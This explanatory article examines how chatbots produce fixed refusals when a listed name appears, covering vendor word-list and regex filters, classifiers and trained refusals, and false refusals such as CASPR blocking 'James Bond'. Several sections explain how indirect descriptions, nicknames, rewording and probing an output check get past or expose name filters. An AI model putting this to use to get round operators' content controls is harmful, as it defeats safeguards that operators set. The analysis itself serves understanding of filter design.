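# Name-triggered refusals in chatbots and why indirect descriptions get past them

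## What a fixed reply is and where it enters a chatbot

A fixed reply, or canned response, is text that someone wrote in advance and that a chatbot shows in place of an answer the model generates. Some chatbots show the same one whenever a particular name or phrase appears. A trigger is a word, name, pattern of characters or topic that sets off the reply when software detects it. A name filter is a rule that blocks or replaces text containing a listed personal name. The best-known case is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which has stopped when it reached certain people's names, but companies that sell access to models also offer word blocking as a standard feature.

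In an invented example, Ilse Varnholt was mayor of the town of Dunmarrow until 2019, and the operator of an assistant (the company that built it on top of someone's model) has put her name on a list. When a user asks what Ilse Varnholt did about the harbour, the assistant replies, "I'm unable to help with that." The user then asks what the mayor of Dunmarrow did about the harbour in 2018, and the assistant explains that the mayor closed it to freight and sold two piers. The model had the same facts both times, but only the first question used her name.

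### The path of a message

Many products check the user's message before the model answers it. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the sequence for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. Bedrock checks the message against all the operator's rules in parallel, to save time. If any rule is triggered, Bedrock discards whatever the model was doing and sends the user a message that the operator configured, with nothing in it from the model. The operator does not pay for the model call.

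A message that passes the input check goes to the model with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and often with earlier turns and search results. AWS lets developers apply the check only to the user's current message. A listed name in a retrieved document would then reach the model, although the same name typed by the user would not.

The output check then tests the model's answer before or while the user sees it. If the answer fails, Bedrock replaces it with preset text or masks the offending part. Some systems try to repair the answer first. *PLLuM* (2025), which documents a family of Polish language models, describes Guard, a program between the user and the model that filters each direction independently. When an answer fails, Guard can send the model an internal prompt to repair it and then check the new version, or it can return a fixed text.

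Last, the application decides what appears on the screen. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models, advises them to write their own message for users, or to retry a refused request on another Claude model so that the user never sees a refusal. So the message a user sees may come from a different company than the check that fired.

Chatbots commonly display an answer while the model is still producing it, which is why a reply can start normally and then break off. The operator must choose whether to check text before or after showing it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the manual page for a toolkit of such checks, lists showing it first as the default. The software collects 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), sends them to the user, and only then checks them. If the text fails the check, the stream ends with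 an error, but the user has already received that text. Two hundred tokens is a longish paragraph, so a blocked name could be visible for a moment before the answer stops. Each check also covers the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so a name split between two chunks is still checked as a whole.

Bedrock does the opposite by default, buffering each chunk until the scan is complete, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Operators who care more about speed can switch to a mode that sends text immediately and blocks only the later chunks. PLLuM's Guard turns off its repair function during streaming because earlier fragments may already have reached the user. Instead, it aborts at the first violation and sends a refusal.

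### Five ways to produce a refusal

In **exact string matching**, software compares the text with a list of blocked strings. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes word filters of this kind and gives competitors' names as an example of what an operator might block. An entry for "Ilse Varnholt" catches that string even when the question isn't about her, but misses any other way of referring to her.

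A **pattern match** uses a regular expression, which describes a set of strings. For example, `I(lse|\.) +Varnholt` matches "Ilse Varnholt" and "I. Varnholt", with one or more spaces between the two parts. AWS accepts custom regular expressions in its sensitive information filter.

A **classifier** is a model that scores text for a category, such as "election question", regardless of the exact wording. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) writes the version that model providers run as a simple rule. The check computes a risk score S(y) for an answer y and lets the answer through if S(y) ≤ τ, where τ is a preset threshold. Otherwise it returns nothing. An operator can also use a second language model that returns "accept" or "reject". A classifier for Dunmarrow politics might well stop both harbour questions.

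An operator can write a rule such as "Do not discuss former mayors" into the system prompt, the chatbot's standing instructions. No separate software enforces the rule. The model receives it as text alongside the question and usually follows it, but which questions it covers depends on how the model interprets it.

In a **trained refusal**, the model declines a request because it learned to do so in training, for example from human ratings of its answers. There is no list to inspect. According to *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a model picks its words probabilistically, so these refusals can be somewhat random.

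Only the exact match and the pattern match are strictly hardcoded, because a person wrote both the trigger and the reply. A classifier is partly hardcoded because its reply can be fixed text and a person chose its threshold, but training determined which texts score above that threshold. A system-prompt rule may dictate a reply word for word, but the model still determines when the rule applies. A trained refusal is not hardcoded, even if it sounds mechanical.

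The same model can be used with a name list in one product and without one in another. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of vendors' documentation, reports that OpenAI's framework for building agents provides the structure for checks on inputs, outputs and tools but leaves developers to write the rules.

### Telling them apart from outside

Any of the five can produce the same polite refusal. In August 2025, a developer on Microsoft's Azure service had switched off the content filters but was still getting "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." A moderator on Microsoft's support forum, Jha (2025), answered that the likely cause was a refusal inside the model. Jha could not be certain even though the developer had access to the settings, and an ordinary user has much less to go on. Some signs can help identify the source of a refusal, but none is conclusive.

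One sign of a fixed reply is identical wording. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models about political figures and counted a refusal as canned if exactly the same text came back at least a set number of times, reasoning that a model composing each reply afresh would vary it. But some models vary their refusals very little, so a bare apology can repeat even without a filter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, collected refusals from 16 models and found that 92% of GPT-4o's gave no reason, as did 77% and 68% of those from two Llama 3.1 models, often in a near-template. Repetition seems better evidence when the sentence is long or peculiar, such as one that recommends a particular search engine. Evaluators who run the filter themselves can search for its exact string. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *0%, 45%, or 99%* and found that the filter had produced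 between 0% and 99% of the refusals credited to it, depending on what text it received.

An error instead of a sentence is stronger evidence of separate software, because a model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's documentation lists three forms of refusal: a special stop signal when a classifier intervenes during streaming, an error code when the input fails validation, and normal text when the model itself refuses. *Beyond Training* reports that Google also gives developers reason codes for blocked responses. These codes go to the developer, whose application determines what the user sees.

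Even a developer may learn only that a filter blocked a prompt, not which text triggered it. In the experiments behind *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), two providers hosted in China rejected large batches of ordinary encyclopedia text with an error that covered the whole prompt. The researchers needed 105 requests to find the individual triggers for one provider, Moonshot, by cutting the text down step by step. Moonshot's filter was also inconsistent. It blocked ten identical requests in a row after letting the same prompt through twice. The researchers therefore accepted a block immediately but a pass only after three in a row. Likewise, a rephrased question that "worked" once may have passed by luck.

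If a chatbot's consumer app refuses a request that the same model answers through the developer interface, the app probably adds its own check or system prompt. Noels and colleagues tried to approximate this comparison with Google's Gemini and got far more errors with the default safety filters on than with the adjustable ones off. The comparison is imperfect because they reproduced the app's default filter settings instead of querying the app itself, and because the two set-ups used different versions of Gemini.

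When a company publishes its model for download, anyone can compare the hosted copy with a local one. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, treats the error codes from Alibaba's Qwen3 Max as a sign of filtering on the server and notes that people who run models locally may see different behaviour. It also cites earlier work in which the political refusals of DeepSeek's R1 model carried over into models trained on its outputs. A filter on DeepSeek's servers would not explain refusals in those models, so R1 itself had learned at least part of the restriction.

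### Refusing and deflecting

A deflection avoids the question without an explicit refusal. Noels and colleagues recorded one from the Russian model YandexGPT. When asked about a public figure, it replied that many sites on the internet have information on the topic and linked to a search page. The researchers classed YandexGPT among the models that use canned text, so a fixed reply can be a deflection as well as a refusal.

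Li and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme for making this distinction, based on pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people do with words. They ask first whether the response delivered what the user requested, then what reason it gave for not doing so, and then how it expressed the non-compliance. Non-compliance is explicit if the response contains a phrase that directly negates the requested action, such as "I can't help with that." It is implicit if the phrase expresses only reluctance or discomfort, or if the reader has to infer the refusal. A switch of topic is a separate feature that can accompany either form. The scheme has no category called deflection, and the nearest equivalent is implicit non-compliance without any refusing phrase, often with a switch of topic.

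Li and colleagues applied the scheme to 3,200 responses to harmful requests. In 77%, the model replied without complying, and about 90% of those refusals were explicit. But 55% of the refusals included an offer to discuss or help with something else, so most of these offers must have accompanied an explicit refusal. An offer to change the subject is therefore a poor sign of deflection on its own. The requests were for things like help with crimes, and questions about a politician may not produce the same proportions. They also set aside the 2% of cases in which a safety filter returned an error, because there was no text in the model's voice to classify.

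Refusing and changing the subject may be closely related inside a trained model. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that when researchers suppressed internal features linked to refusal in Google's Gemma 2, the model often stopped saying "I cannot" but changed the subject instead of answering fully. A fall in explicit refusals is therefore weak evidence that users are getting more information.

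Counting refusal words misses replies that swap a sensitive subject for a harmless label, because those replies contain no refusal words. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) rejects keyword counts for this reason and uses a language model to judge all 21,708 responses instead. Keyword counts can also flag answers that aren't refusals. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a keyword detector marked a good answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

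### Misses and false refusals

A control fails when it lets through something the operator meant it to stop (a miss) or blocks a harmless request (a false refusal). Which cases count as misses depends on what the operator wanted. The answer about the harbour is a miss if the operator wanted to keep the assistant from discussing Ilse Varnholt at all, but not if the aim was only to keep her name off the screen and the answer did not contain it. If a student asks about the ferns of a botanist who is also called Ilse Varnholt and gets the stock sentence, that is a false refusal under either aim.

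Operators can measure both errors before they block anything. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that runs the checks without acting on the text, so the operator can look for false positives (false refusals) and false negatives (misses) and adjust the settings.

It also matters which part of the product makes the error. The Jev study put a classifier in front of a language model and recorded where each prompt stopped. The classifier blocked 698 prompts from two collections of unsafe requests. It also blocked 24 harmless prompts, and the model refused three more. These harmless prompts came from XSTest, a collection of questions built to look dangerous, so the count is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would run into the filter. But the classifier caused most of the system's false refusals, and retraining the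 model would not have removed those.

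## What published rules and exposed word lists show

### CASPR and the word "bond"

In *CASPR*, Basu, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe how a list of triggers they had to write themselves misfired. The list was for a socialbot (a chatbot for casual conversation) that their university team entered in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. The competition's rules required teams to filter offensive remarks and anything potentially sensitive about alcohol, disability, finance, law, emergencies, medicine, politics, psychology, religion, sex, society or violence. It is hard to chat for long about films, family and travel without touching on one of these topics.

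The team compiled a blacklist of phrases for the twelve categories, and CASPR first checked whatever a user said against it. If a phrase matched, CASPR gave a canned response meant to ease the tension and keep the conversation going. Otherwise it collected candidate replies from several programs, filtered out the sensitive ones and ranked the rest. The output check could work without the user noticing. For instance, if a news story failed the test for offensive language, CASPR picked another at random.

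The input check was much more noticeable. Users became frustrated when they mentioned James Bond and CASPR refused to continue because "bond" is a financial term. The software had applied the team's rule exactly as written. Basu and colleagues say the rate of such false refusals was high but give no figure. They spent most of their filtering work on loosening the match.

Their simplest remedy was a whitelist of harmless phrases that matched the blacklist. Their examples were "share", "oh my god" and "Chinese food", which suggests that the blacklist had some very broad entries, perhaps "god" and "Chinese" on their own. The team picked these phrases out of recorded conversations, so a phrase was probably whitelisted only after it had caused trouble for a user. They also exempted phrases about COVID-19, which the medical category would otherwise have caught during the pandemic, and wrote a separate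 module to handle them.

For James Bond, the team made CASPR treat a recognised name as a single unit. It then compared "James Bond" as a whole with the blacklist, so the surname no longer matched "bond". CASPR recognised names mostly by comparing the user's words with lists of titles and names from public sources such as the film database IMDb, so in this case a list of names helped prevent refusals. But the fix works only when CASPR recognises the name. On the one suitable test set the team could find, it recognised 63% of film titles and 61% of actors. If real conversations were similar, CASPR would still have checked more than a third of those titles and names against the blacklist word by word.

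In their boldest change, Basu and colleagues trained a classifier to separate factual questions from open-ended ones and treated every factual question as harmless. This must have removed many false refusals, but it could also let sensitive questions through. For example, "When did Ilse Varnholt leave office?" would pass because it is factual, even if her name were on the list. They do not report how many sensitive questions got through this way, so we can't tell whether the change was worthwhile.

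Looser matching can also slow a chatbot down. CASPR became slower when the team added a general-purpose library for recognising names. The team also found that users gave lower scores when replies took longer. Looking up a word in a list takes almost no time, which may be partly why developers still do it.

The generic fixed replies to sensitive words annoyed users, so the team collected 272 clean jokes for children and had CASPR tell one after consecutive offensive remarks. CASPR's average rating rose from an initial 1.5 to about 3 after the team added the jokes, a news module and other improvements, so it is unclear how much the jokes contributed. The team also noticed that many users said something offensive after a poor or repeated reply, then quit and gave the lowest rating. Offensive remarks would also have triggered the filter, so one bad fixed reply could easily lead to another.

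### Pre-written answers for a fictional character

Competition rules required CASPR's developers to use the filter, but Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fictional Worlds, Real Connections*, added fixed replies because their model made things up. They ran two fictional characters in an online community for an unreleased game, using OpenAI's GPT-3 to write the dialogue. When players asked the first character, David, for the name of a company's boss, GPT-3 invented one. As players kept asking about this man, GPT-3 supplied more details, and the team eventually wrote him into the story.

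For the second character, Catherine, they wrote some answers in advance, such as her age and facts about the cities and gangs in the game. A word filter scanned messages in both directions for offensive keywords. A separate module, the Clue Finder, compared each incoming message with a list of prepared entries. If it found a match, Catherine returned the pre-written text, sometimes with a picture, without calling GPT-3. This saved time and money on basic questions.

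The Clue Finder matched sentences by meaning. It used a language model that converts each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Software commonly measures the similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* as *a·b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. So an entry such as "Give me some information about Domain" (Domain is the villainous company in the game) could also match "What do you know about Domain?" Someone testing Catherine from outside might therefore find that several different wordings brought back the same fixed reply, because a similarity score triggered it rather than an exact phrase.

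Players found the fixed replies limiting. Sun and colleagues interviewed eight of the community's most active members and linked the pre-written text to complaints about repetition and contradictions. Contradictions are unsurprising, since pre-written text can't take account of what GPT-3 has just said. One player would prefer generated answers even if they sometimes wandered off topic. The same group rather liked it when Catherine refused things in her own words. She turned down one player's request for a date, and several players thought her reluctance made her more realistic. Eight enthusiasts are a small sample, but CASPR's users had also disliked generic replies.

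### Setting up a word list today

A developer can now get a word list working in a few minutes. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* explains how to do it in Bedrock. Microsoft has one guide to blocklists for the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure and another for Azure AI Content Safety, a service that checks any text a developer sends it. NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration* describes pattern matching in the NeMo Guardrails toolkit.

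| Product | What an entry can be | Limits | What it checks | Result of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Exact word or phrase | 10,000 entries of up to three words | Prompts, answers or both | The operator's own message |
| Azure OpenAI | Exact string or regular expression | 10,000 entries per list, 1,000 characters each | Prompts, answers or both | An error, or an answer that breaks off |
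| Azure AI Content Safety | Word or phrase | 10,000 entries across all lists, 128 characters each | Any text the developer submits | The matching entry and its position |
| NeMo Guardrails patterns | Regular expression | None stated | Prompts, answers and retrieved documents | A fixed reply, or removal of the document passage |

The length limits matter more for blocking references to people than for blocking swear words. "Ilse Varnholt" and "mayor of Dunmarrow" fit in a Bedrock entry, but "former mayor of Dunmarrow" is one word too long. All three fit in an Azure entry. With either product, the operator has to think of each phrase in advance.

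In Bedrock, the operator types the entries or uploads a file, and can choose blocking or detect mode separately for prompts and answers. The operator also writes one message for blocked prompts and another for blocked answers, or ticks a box to use the same message for both. AWS requires these messages in every set of rules but offers default wording, so two unrelated products may show users the same sentence because neither operator changed it. AWS also maintains a ready-made profanity list and updates it continually, so a product's triggers can change without any action by its operator.

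Azure leaves more to the developer. If a prompt matches the list, the developer's program receives an error, and the developer has to decide what to show the user. In Microsoft's example, an operator's own list, named "pizza", blocks a prompt, but the error message attributes the block to Azure OpenAI's content management policy and adds, "Please modify your prompt and retry." An application that showed this message unchanged would direct the user's complaint to Microsoft instead of the operator. It would also encourage the user to reword the prompt, which is the easiest way to get past a list of exact words.

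If the model's answer contains a match, the request still counts as successful, but the answer stops, with a note in the data that a content filter ended it. A developer who overlooks that note may mistake the result for an ordinary fault.

Microsoft also lets operators manage these lists in its Foundry portal, where they can turn on a prebuilt English profanity list alongside their own entries. The feature is still in preview. It works only with Azure OpenAI models, so an operator who adds another company's model to the same product would need another way to block the name there.

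### Small choices in the matching code

NVIDIA publishes the code for a very simple list, so anyone can follow exactly what it does. The example in NVIDIA's guide to output checks is a company chatbot that must not reveal proprietary technology. After the model has written an answer, a short program goes through a list of blocked terms and applies this test to each:

`if term in bot_response.lower()`

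The program converts the answer to lower case and looks for the term anywhere in it. If the term appears, the chatbot replies, "I cannot talk about proprietary technology."

Converting the answer to lower case works in NVIDIA's example because all the terms on its list are in lower case. Suppose an operator copies the code and adds "Ilse Varnholt" to the list with the usual capitals. The program converts the name in the answer to "ilse varnholt" but leaves the list entry unchanged, so the two never match. The filter would miss every mention of her, but the operator would believe that it worked.

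The test also ignores the boundaries between words. If an operator entered the surname Lee as "lee", the chatbot would stop the model from writing "sleep" or "fleet". This is a worse version of the James Bond problem, because CASPR was triggered only when "bond" appeared as a word.

NVIDIA's pattern-matching feature can avoid this by marking word boundaries. In the company's example, a pattern for the whole word "password" matches neither "passwords" nor "mypassword", so an operator who wants to match the plural must specify it. The feature is also case-sensitive unless the operator changes a setting, so a pattern for "Ilse Varnholt" would by default miss "ilse varnholt".

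Two features of one toolkit can therefore mishandle the same name in different ways. Both failures come from decisions about capitals and word boundaries, not from clever rewording, and an operator may not know about those decisions.

NVIDIA's guide also includes a false refusal, although it presents the result as a success. A user asks for a sentence containing the word "proprietary", and the model writes a harmless one about keeping the company's information confidential. A second language model checks the answer against the company's policy and finds nothing to block, but the word list then blocks it for containing "proprietary".

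In this test, the second language model checked both the prompt and the answer, which accounted for 0.75 of the 1.42 seconds that all model calls took. The word list required no model call. Checks that assess meaning add some delay, and they make errors too.

### Which side the check is on

Another of NVIDIA's examples shows why an operator might check the answer as well as the question. A user reports a misspelling in the company slogan and asks for the correct word. The question passes the input check because it contains no insult, but the output check blocks the answer because the corrected word is "idiot". A language model made that decision, but a word list would also have caught the insult if it covered the answer and not just the question.

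The same holds for names. If Ilse Varnholt's name is only on the input list, a user who asks about the mayor of Dunmarrow may well get an answer that names her. If it is only on the output list, the model can discuss her when a question uses her name, as long as the answer calls her "she" or "the mayor". Putting her name on both lists closes these two gaps, but not the one in the harbour example.

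NeMo Guardrails can also apply patterns to retrieved documents. It removes any passage that matches and gives the model the rest, without sending the user a fixed reply. An assistant that searches a town's archive could therefore lose every passage naming Ilse Varnholt and still answer from what remained. The user would probably conclude that the archive had little about her. I think this is the hardest of these settings to detect from outside, because the user sees no refusal.

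When NeMo's pattern matching blocks a question or an answer, the chatbot says, "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." In NVIDIA's guide, it says the same thing when the language model that checks answers blocks one, so the wording doesn't show which check caused the refusal.

### The list inside GitHub Copilot

These documents explain how an operator could write a list, but not what any company has put on one. New York University's *Banned* reports a rare exception. In 2021, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist there, found that GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, came with a coded list of 1,170 words. The list kept Copilot from responding to text that contained those words and from producing them.

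Many of the entries were offensive terms, but the list also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users. He suspected companies were less worried about regulation than about becoming the subject of the next viral thread. This is his interpretation, not GitHub's explanation, but words like "liberal" are hard to explain as protection from abuse.

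GitHub had stored the words as hashes. A hash function turns text into a code, and the same text always gives the same code. The software can therefore hash each word it encounters and look for the result in its list, which contains no readable words. Nobody can simply run the function backwards, but anyone who has the list and knows the function can hash a guess and check for a match, and a computer can try a whole dictionary quickly.

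Hashing offers little protection for a list of people. Anyone who suspects that Ilse Varnholt is on the list can check with one guess, and someone with no particular name in mind could try every mayor in the country. A match can be wrong, because two different words can share a code, especially if the codes are short. Hashing also limits the operator to exact matches. An extra letter gives a different code, so a hashed list can't use the patterns that Azure and NeMo Guardrails allow.

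The finding is five years old and doesn't show what Copilot blocks now, but users have continued to suspect a list of blocked words. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion thread for Copilot users, someone in the fashion industry blamed "banned words" and complained that age and gender are basic categories in that work and have nothing to do with politics. Another commenter treated the problem as a bug. Either explanation is possible, so the complaint is weak evidence of a list.

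### From the rule to its error rate

Even a complete list of blocked terms would not show how often it causes false refusals, because that depends on what people ask. If Dunmarrow's town council and a plant nursery both blocked the name "Ilse Varnholt" with identical settings, nearly every match at the council would concern the former mayor. At the nursery, most would concern the botanist of the same name, and nearly all the refusals would be false. The entry "bond" was similarly ill-suited to CASPR, a chatbot designed to talk about films. In a bank's assistant, it would have matched many questions about bonds and very few about James Bond.

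Operators can identify and count at least some false refusals from their logs. NVIDIA's software logs which pattern matched, and if an operator turns on Bedrock's logs, AWS records the blocked text there in plain form. An operator who blocks a name to protect someone's privacy may therefore end up with a file of blocked messages about that person. AWS advises operators who don't want this to turn the logs off, but then they can't use them to check for false refusals.

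Misses are harder to count, because a message that passes the list leaves no record of a match. To find them, someone has to read the unblocked conversations and decide which ones the list should have stopped.

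## Why a list of names cannot cover a person

An operator who blocks "Ilse Varnholt" in both questions and answers still can't stop the assistant from explaining what the mayor of Dunmarrow did about the harbour. Adding more names to the list won't help. The argument goes like this:

1. A name filter compares text with a list of strings.
2. The operator wants to prevent answers about a person, and a person isn't a string.
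3. Many strings can pick out the same person, and the operator can list only some of them.
4. If a model can answer a question that uses an unlisted string, the filter won't stop it.
5. So some answers about the person get through, however long the list is.

Most of this argument rests on logic, but it takes experiments to find out whether a model can identify the right person from a description, and their results vary a good deal.

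*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, such as a ban on slurs from a given set, from semantic rules, such as a ban on instructions for illegal activities. It defines *P* as the set of permitted strings, and the control replaces any string outside *P* with a fixed reply. For a name filter, *P* contains every string without a listed name. It therefore includes "The mayor closed the harbour to freight", which refers to a person without naming them, and adding a thousand more names to the list would not change that. The operator is using a syntactic rule to pursue a semantic aim.

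### Names and descriptions

"Ilse Varnholt" is a name. "The mayor of Dunmarrow in 2018" is what philosophers call a definite description, a phrase that picks out the one person or thing that fits it. In "On Denoting" (1905), Bertrand Russell argued that a sentence containing such a phrase makes a claim about how many things fit. On his account, "The mayor of Dunmarrow in 2018 closed the harbour" means:

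∃x (M(x) ∧ ∀y (M(y) → y = x) ∧ H(x))

The formula means that exactly one person was mayor of Dunmarrow in 2018, and that person closed the harbour. No part of the formula stands for Ilse Varnholt in particular, although the sentence is true because of what she did.

Saul Kripke argued in his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity* that a name isn't shorthand for a description. If Ilse Varnholt had lost the election, somebody else would have been mayor, but she would still have been Ilse Varnholt. An operator therefore can't use a dictionary of synonyms to turn her name into a list of descriptions. Somebody who knows facts about her has to write the entries.

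A user can also refer to her without using any single phrase that identifies her. Someone might reminisce about the summer when the piers went up for sale and ask what became of the woman in charge. An operator would struggle to write a word-list entry that covers a whole anecdote. *IRC-Bench* (2026) uses similar texts to test whether a model can name an entity that a first-person reminiscence only implies.

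### Where the name can appear

Whether a name filter stops an exchange depends on whether the name appears in the question, the model's answer, or both.

| | Answer contains the name | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Question contains the name | Either check stops it | Only an input check stops it |
| Question does not | Only an output check stops it | Neither check stops it |

Together the two checks stop three of the four cases. The harbour question falls in the fourth.

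The share of conversations that get through depends on how people ask and how the model answers, so three cases out of four doesn't mean 75% of them. A question with a short answer is especially likely to get through. For example, "In what year did the mayor of Dunmarrow close the harbour to freight?" needs only a date, and the user can then refer to the mayor as "she".

An output check can also reveal who is on the list. Suppose a user asks who was mayor of Dunmarrow in 2018 and the answer breaks off, but the same question about 2022 gets a name. The user can then reasonably guess that the 2018 mayor is on the list.

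### Trying to list the descriptions

Suppose the operator also blocks descriptions, and lists ten facts about Ilse Varnholt, including her office, her dates in it, the harbour closure, the sale of the piers, her earlier work as a surveyor and her book about tides. A question can include or omit each fact, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations that mention at least one. If each fact has just five phrasings, the total is 6¹⁰ − 1, or about 60 million.

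These totals exaggerate the difficulty in one respect. A word list finds an entry anywhere in a message, so ten entries would catch all 1,023 selections in the original wording. But then the word "surveyor" alone would trigger the fixed reply, and so would a question about anyone else's book on tides. To avoid this, the operator needs rules that require several facts together, and only for selections that identify her. "A surveyor who wrote about tides" might fit six people, while adding Dunmarrow might leave one. The operator can also skip any selection that contains a smaller identifying one. By Sperner's theorem, a result in combinatorics, that leaves at most 252 rules for ten facts, which a patient operator could write.

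But the operator can't finish the list of facts, because descriptions can be nested without limit, as in "the predecessor of the present mayor" or "the sister of the man who bought the piers". Every news story about Ilse Varnholt also supplies more descriptions. Entries go out of date too. "The previous mayor of Dunmarrow" refers to her only until her successor leaves office, and after that the entry blocks questions about the successor instead.

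It can be hard even to tell whether a description fits only one thing. The questions in *DRBENCHER* (2026) describe an entity through factual clues, and the model has to identify it. Annotators disagreed on 38 of 159 matched pairs of judgements, and in 15 of those cases at least part of the reason was that the question was ambiguous or had more than one possible answer. An operator writing blocking rules in a hurry would probably do worse than researchers writing questions for a benchmark.

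Users can also make up a new name. On Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, people have written about censored politicians using nicknames, which researchers call morphs. If the residents of Dunmarrow started calling Ilse Varnholt "the Harbour Duchess", the phrase would identify her as soon as enough readers understood it, even though she has never been a duchess. In 2013, Huang and colleagues studied how to match such nicknames to their targets. You et al. (2018) consider this the first study of the problem and note that its method needed a large amount of hand-labelled data.

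A censor can block a nickname after working out whom it refers to, but by then users may have moved on to another. With a chatbot, the nickname also has to be one that the model can connect to the person. If "the Harbour Duchess" caught on after the model's training ended, it would pass the filter, but the model might be unable to identify her.

### Five hundred people with one name

A list of names also blocks questions about the wrong people, because many people can share a name. Suppose 500 people are named Ilse Varnholt, the operator wants to protect one of them, and users ask about all 500 equally often. Then 499 of every 500 blocked questions are about someone else.

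Questions are unlikely to be spread evenly, and as with the town council and the plant nursery, the share of false refusals depends on what people ask. If a proportion *s* of the questions concern the protected person, then 1 − *s* of the blocked questions are false refusals. If 90% of the questions are about the former mayor, that share falls to 10%. The filter then looks much better to the operator, but this doesn't help the other 499 people. The assistant still refuses every question that uses the botanist's name, however few people ask about her.

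The operator could require a second clue, such as "mayor" or "Dunmarrow", before the name triggers the fixed reply. Most conversations about the botanist would then no longer trigger it. But neither would "What did Ilse Varnholt do in 2018?", so the operator would get fewer false refusals but miss some questions about the mayor.

### How a model gets from a description to a person

An indirect description helps the user only if the model can connect it with the right facts. The model might do this in two ways, both of which get past a name filter. It may have learned from newspapers that the mayor of Dunmarrow closed the harbour, in which case it can repeat this without working out who the mayor was. Or it may have to combine the facts that Ilse Varnholt was mayor in 2018 and that she closed the harbour, which researchers call two-hop reasoning.

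In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for both hops inside Meta's LLaMA-2 models. In their main example, the model has to complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, but his name is in neither the prompt nor the correct answer, so a filter for his name would block neither.

They made 45,595 prompts of this kind, covering 52 types of fact. To test the first hop, they took the model's internal state at the end of the description and put it through the model's final output stage. This gave them a score:

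*score = log p(first token of the name)*

They then replaced the song in the prompt with "Thriller" and compared the two scores for Stevie Wonder. At the layer where the effect peaked, the right song gave the higher score in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance. So a name can become more prominent inside the model without appearing in the text, which is all a name filter checks.

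To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues altered the model's internal state to raise the score, then checked whether its completion became more like its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the peak, this happened in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance. Both hops occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

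This is only moderate evidence, and the results varied widely between types of fact. Depending on the model, up to 23% of the types showed both hops in more than 64% of prompts, but other types showed almost no sign of them. The method also follows only one route through one layer at a time, so it may undercount how often both hops occur. Someone who tried a single indirect description and failed couldn't conclude much about whether the next one would work.

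*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence from a single example. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers traced the steps through features, which are patterns of internal activity that roughly correspond to concepts, and found features for Texas on the path from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A filter for the word "Texas" would not have matched anything in the original exchange, although Texas connected the question to the answer.

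Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model uses a shortcut from question to answer alongside the two-step route. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they publish are the successes. So their result shows that a model can work this way, but not how often it does.

Newer models can answer many two-step questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. In Redwood Research's *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. One sample question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Most people asking about a mayor would use an easier description, and a chatbot that works through the steps before answering would presumably do better.

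Small models can fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years, says that three other people share those years, and asks about one of the links. The best models with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored about 50%, against 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. One cause, according to earlier work summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), is that a model often retrieves the right middle entity but doesn't use it in its later layers.

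How a model learned a fact also affects whether it can combine that fact with another. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models, including GPT-4o, that were fine-tuned (trained further) on invented facts couldn't combine two of them, but could succeed when one of the two facts was real. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), fine-tuning stores a fact as an answer to give, but the second hop needs it as an entity to reason about. So if Dunmarrow's council fine-tuned an assistant on the town's records, questions about "the mayor" might fail for reasons unrelated to the name filter.

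### Facts that work in only one direction

A model that can describe Ilse Varnholt may be unable to name her from a description. Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated this with invented celebrities in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on two groups of 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The name always came first in one group, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first in the other.

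| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

When the training text put the name before the description, models given the description were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Paraphrases, larger models and more data didn't fix this.

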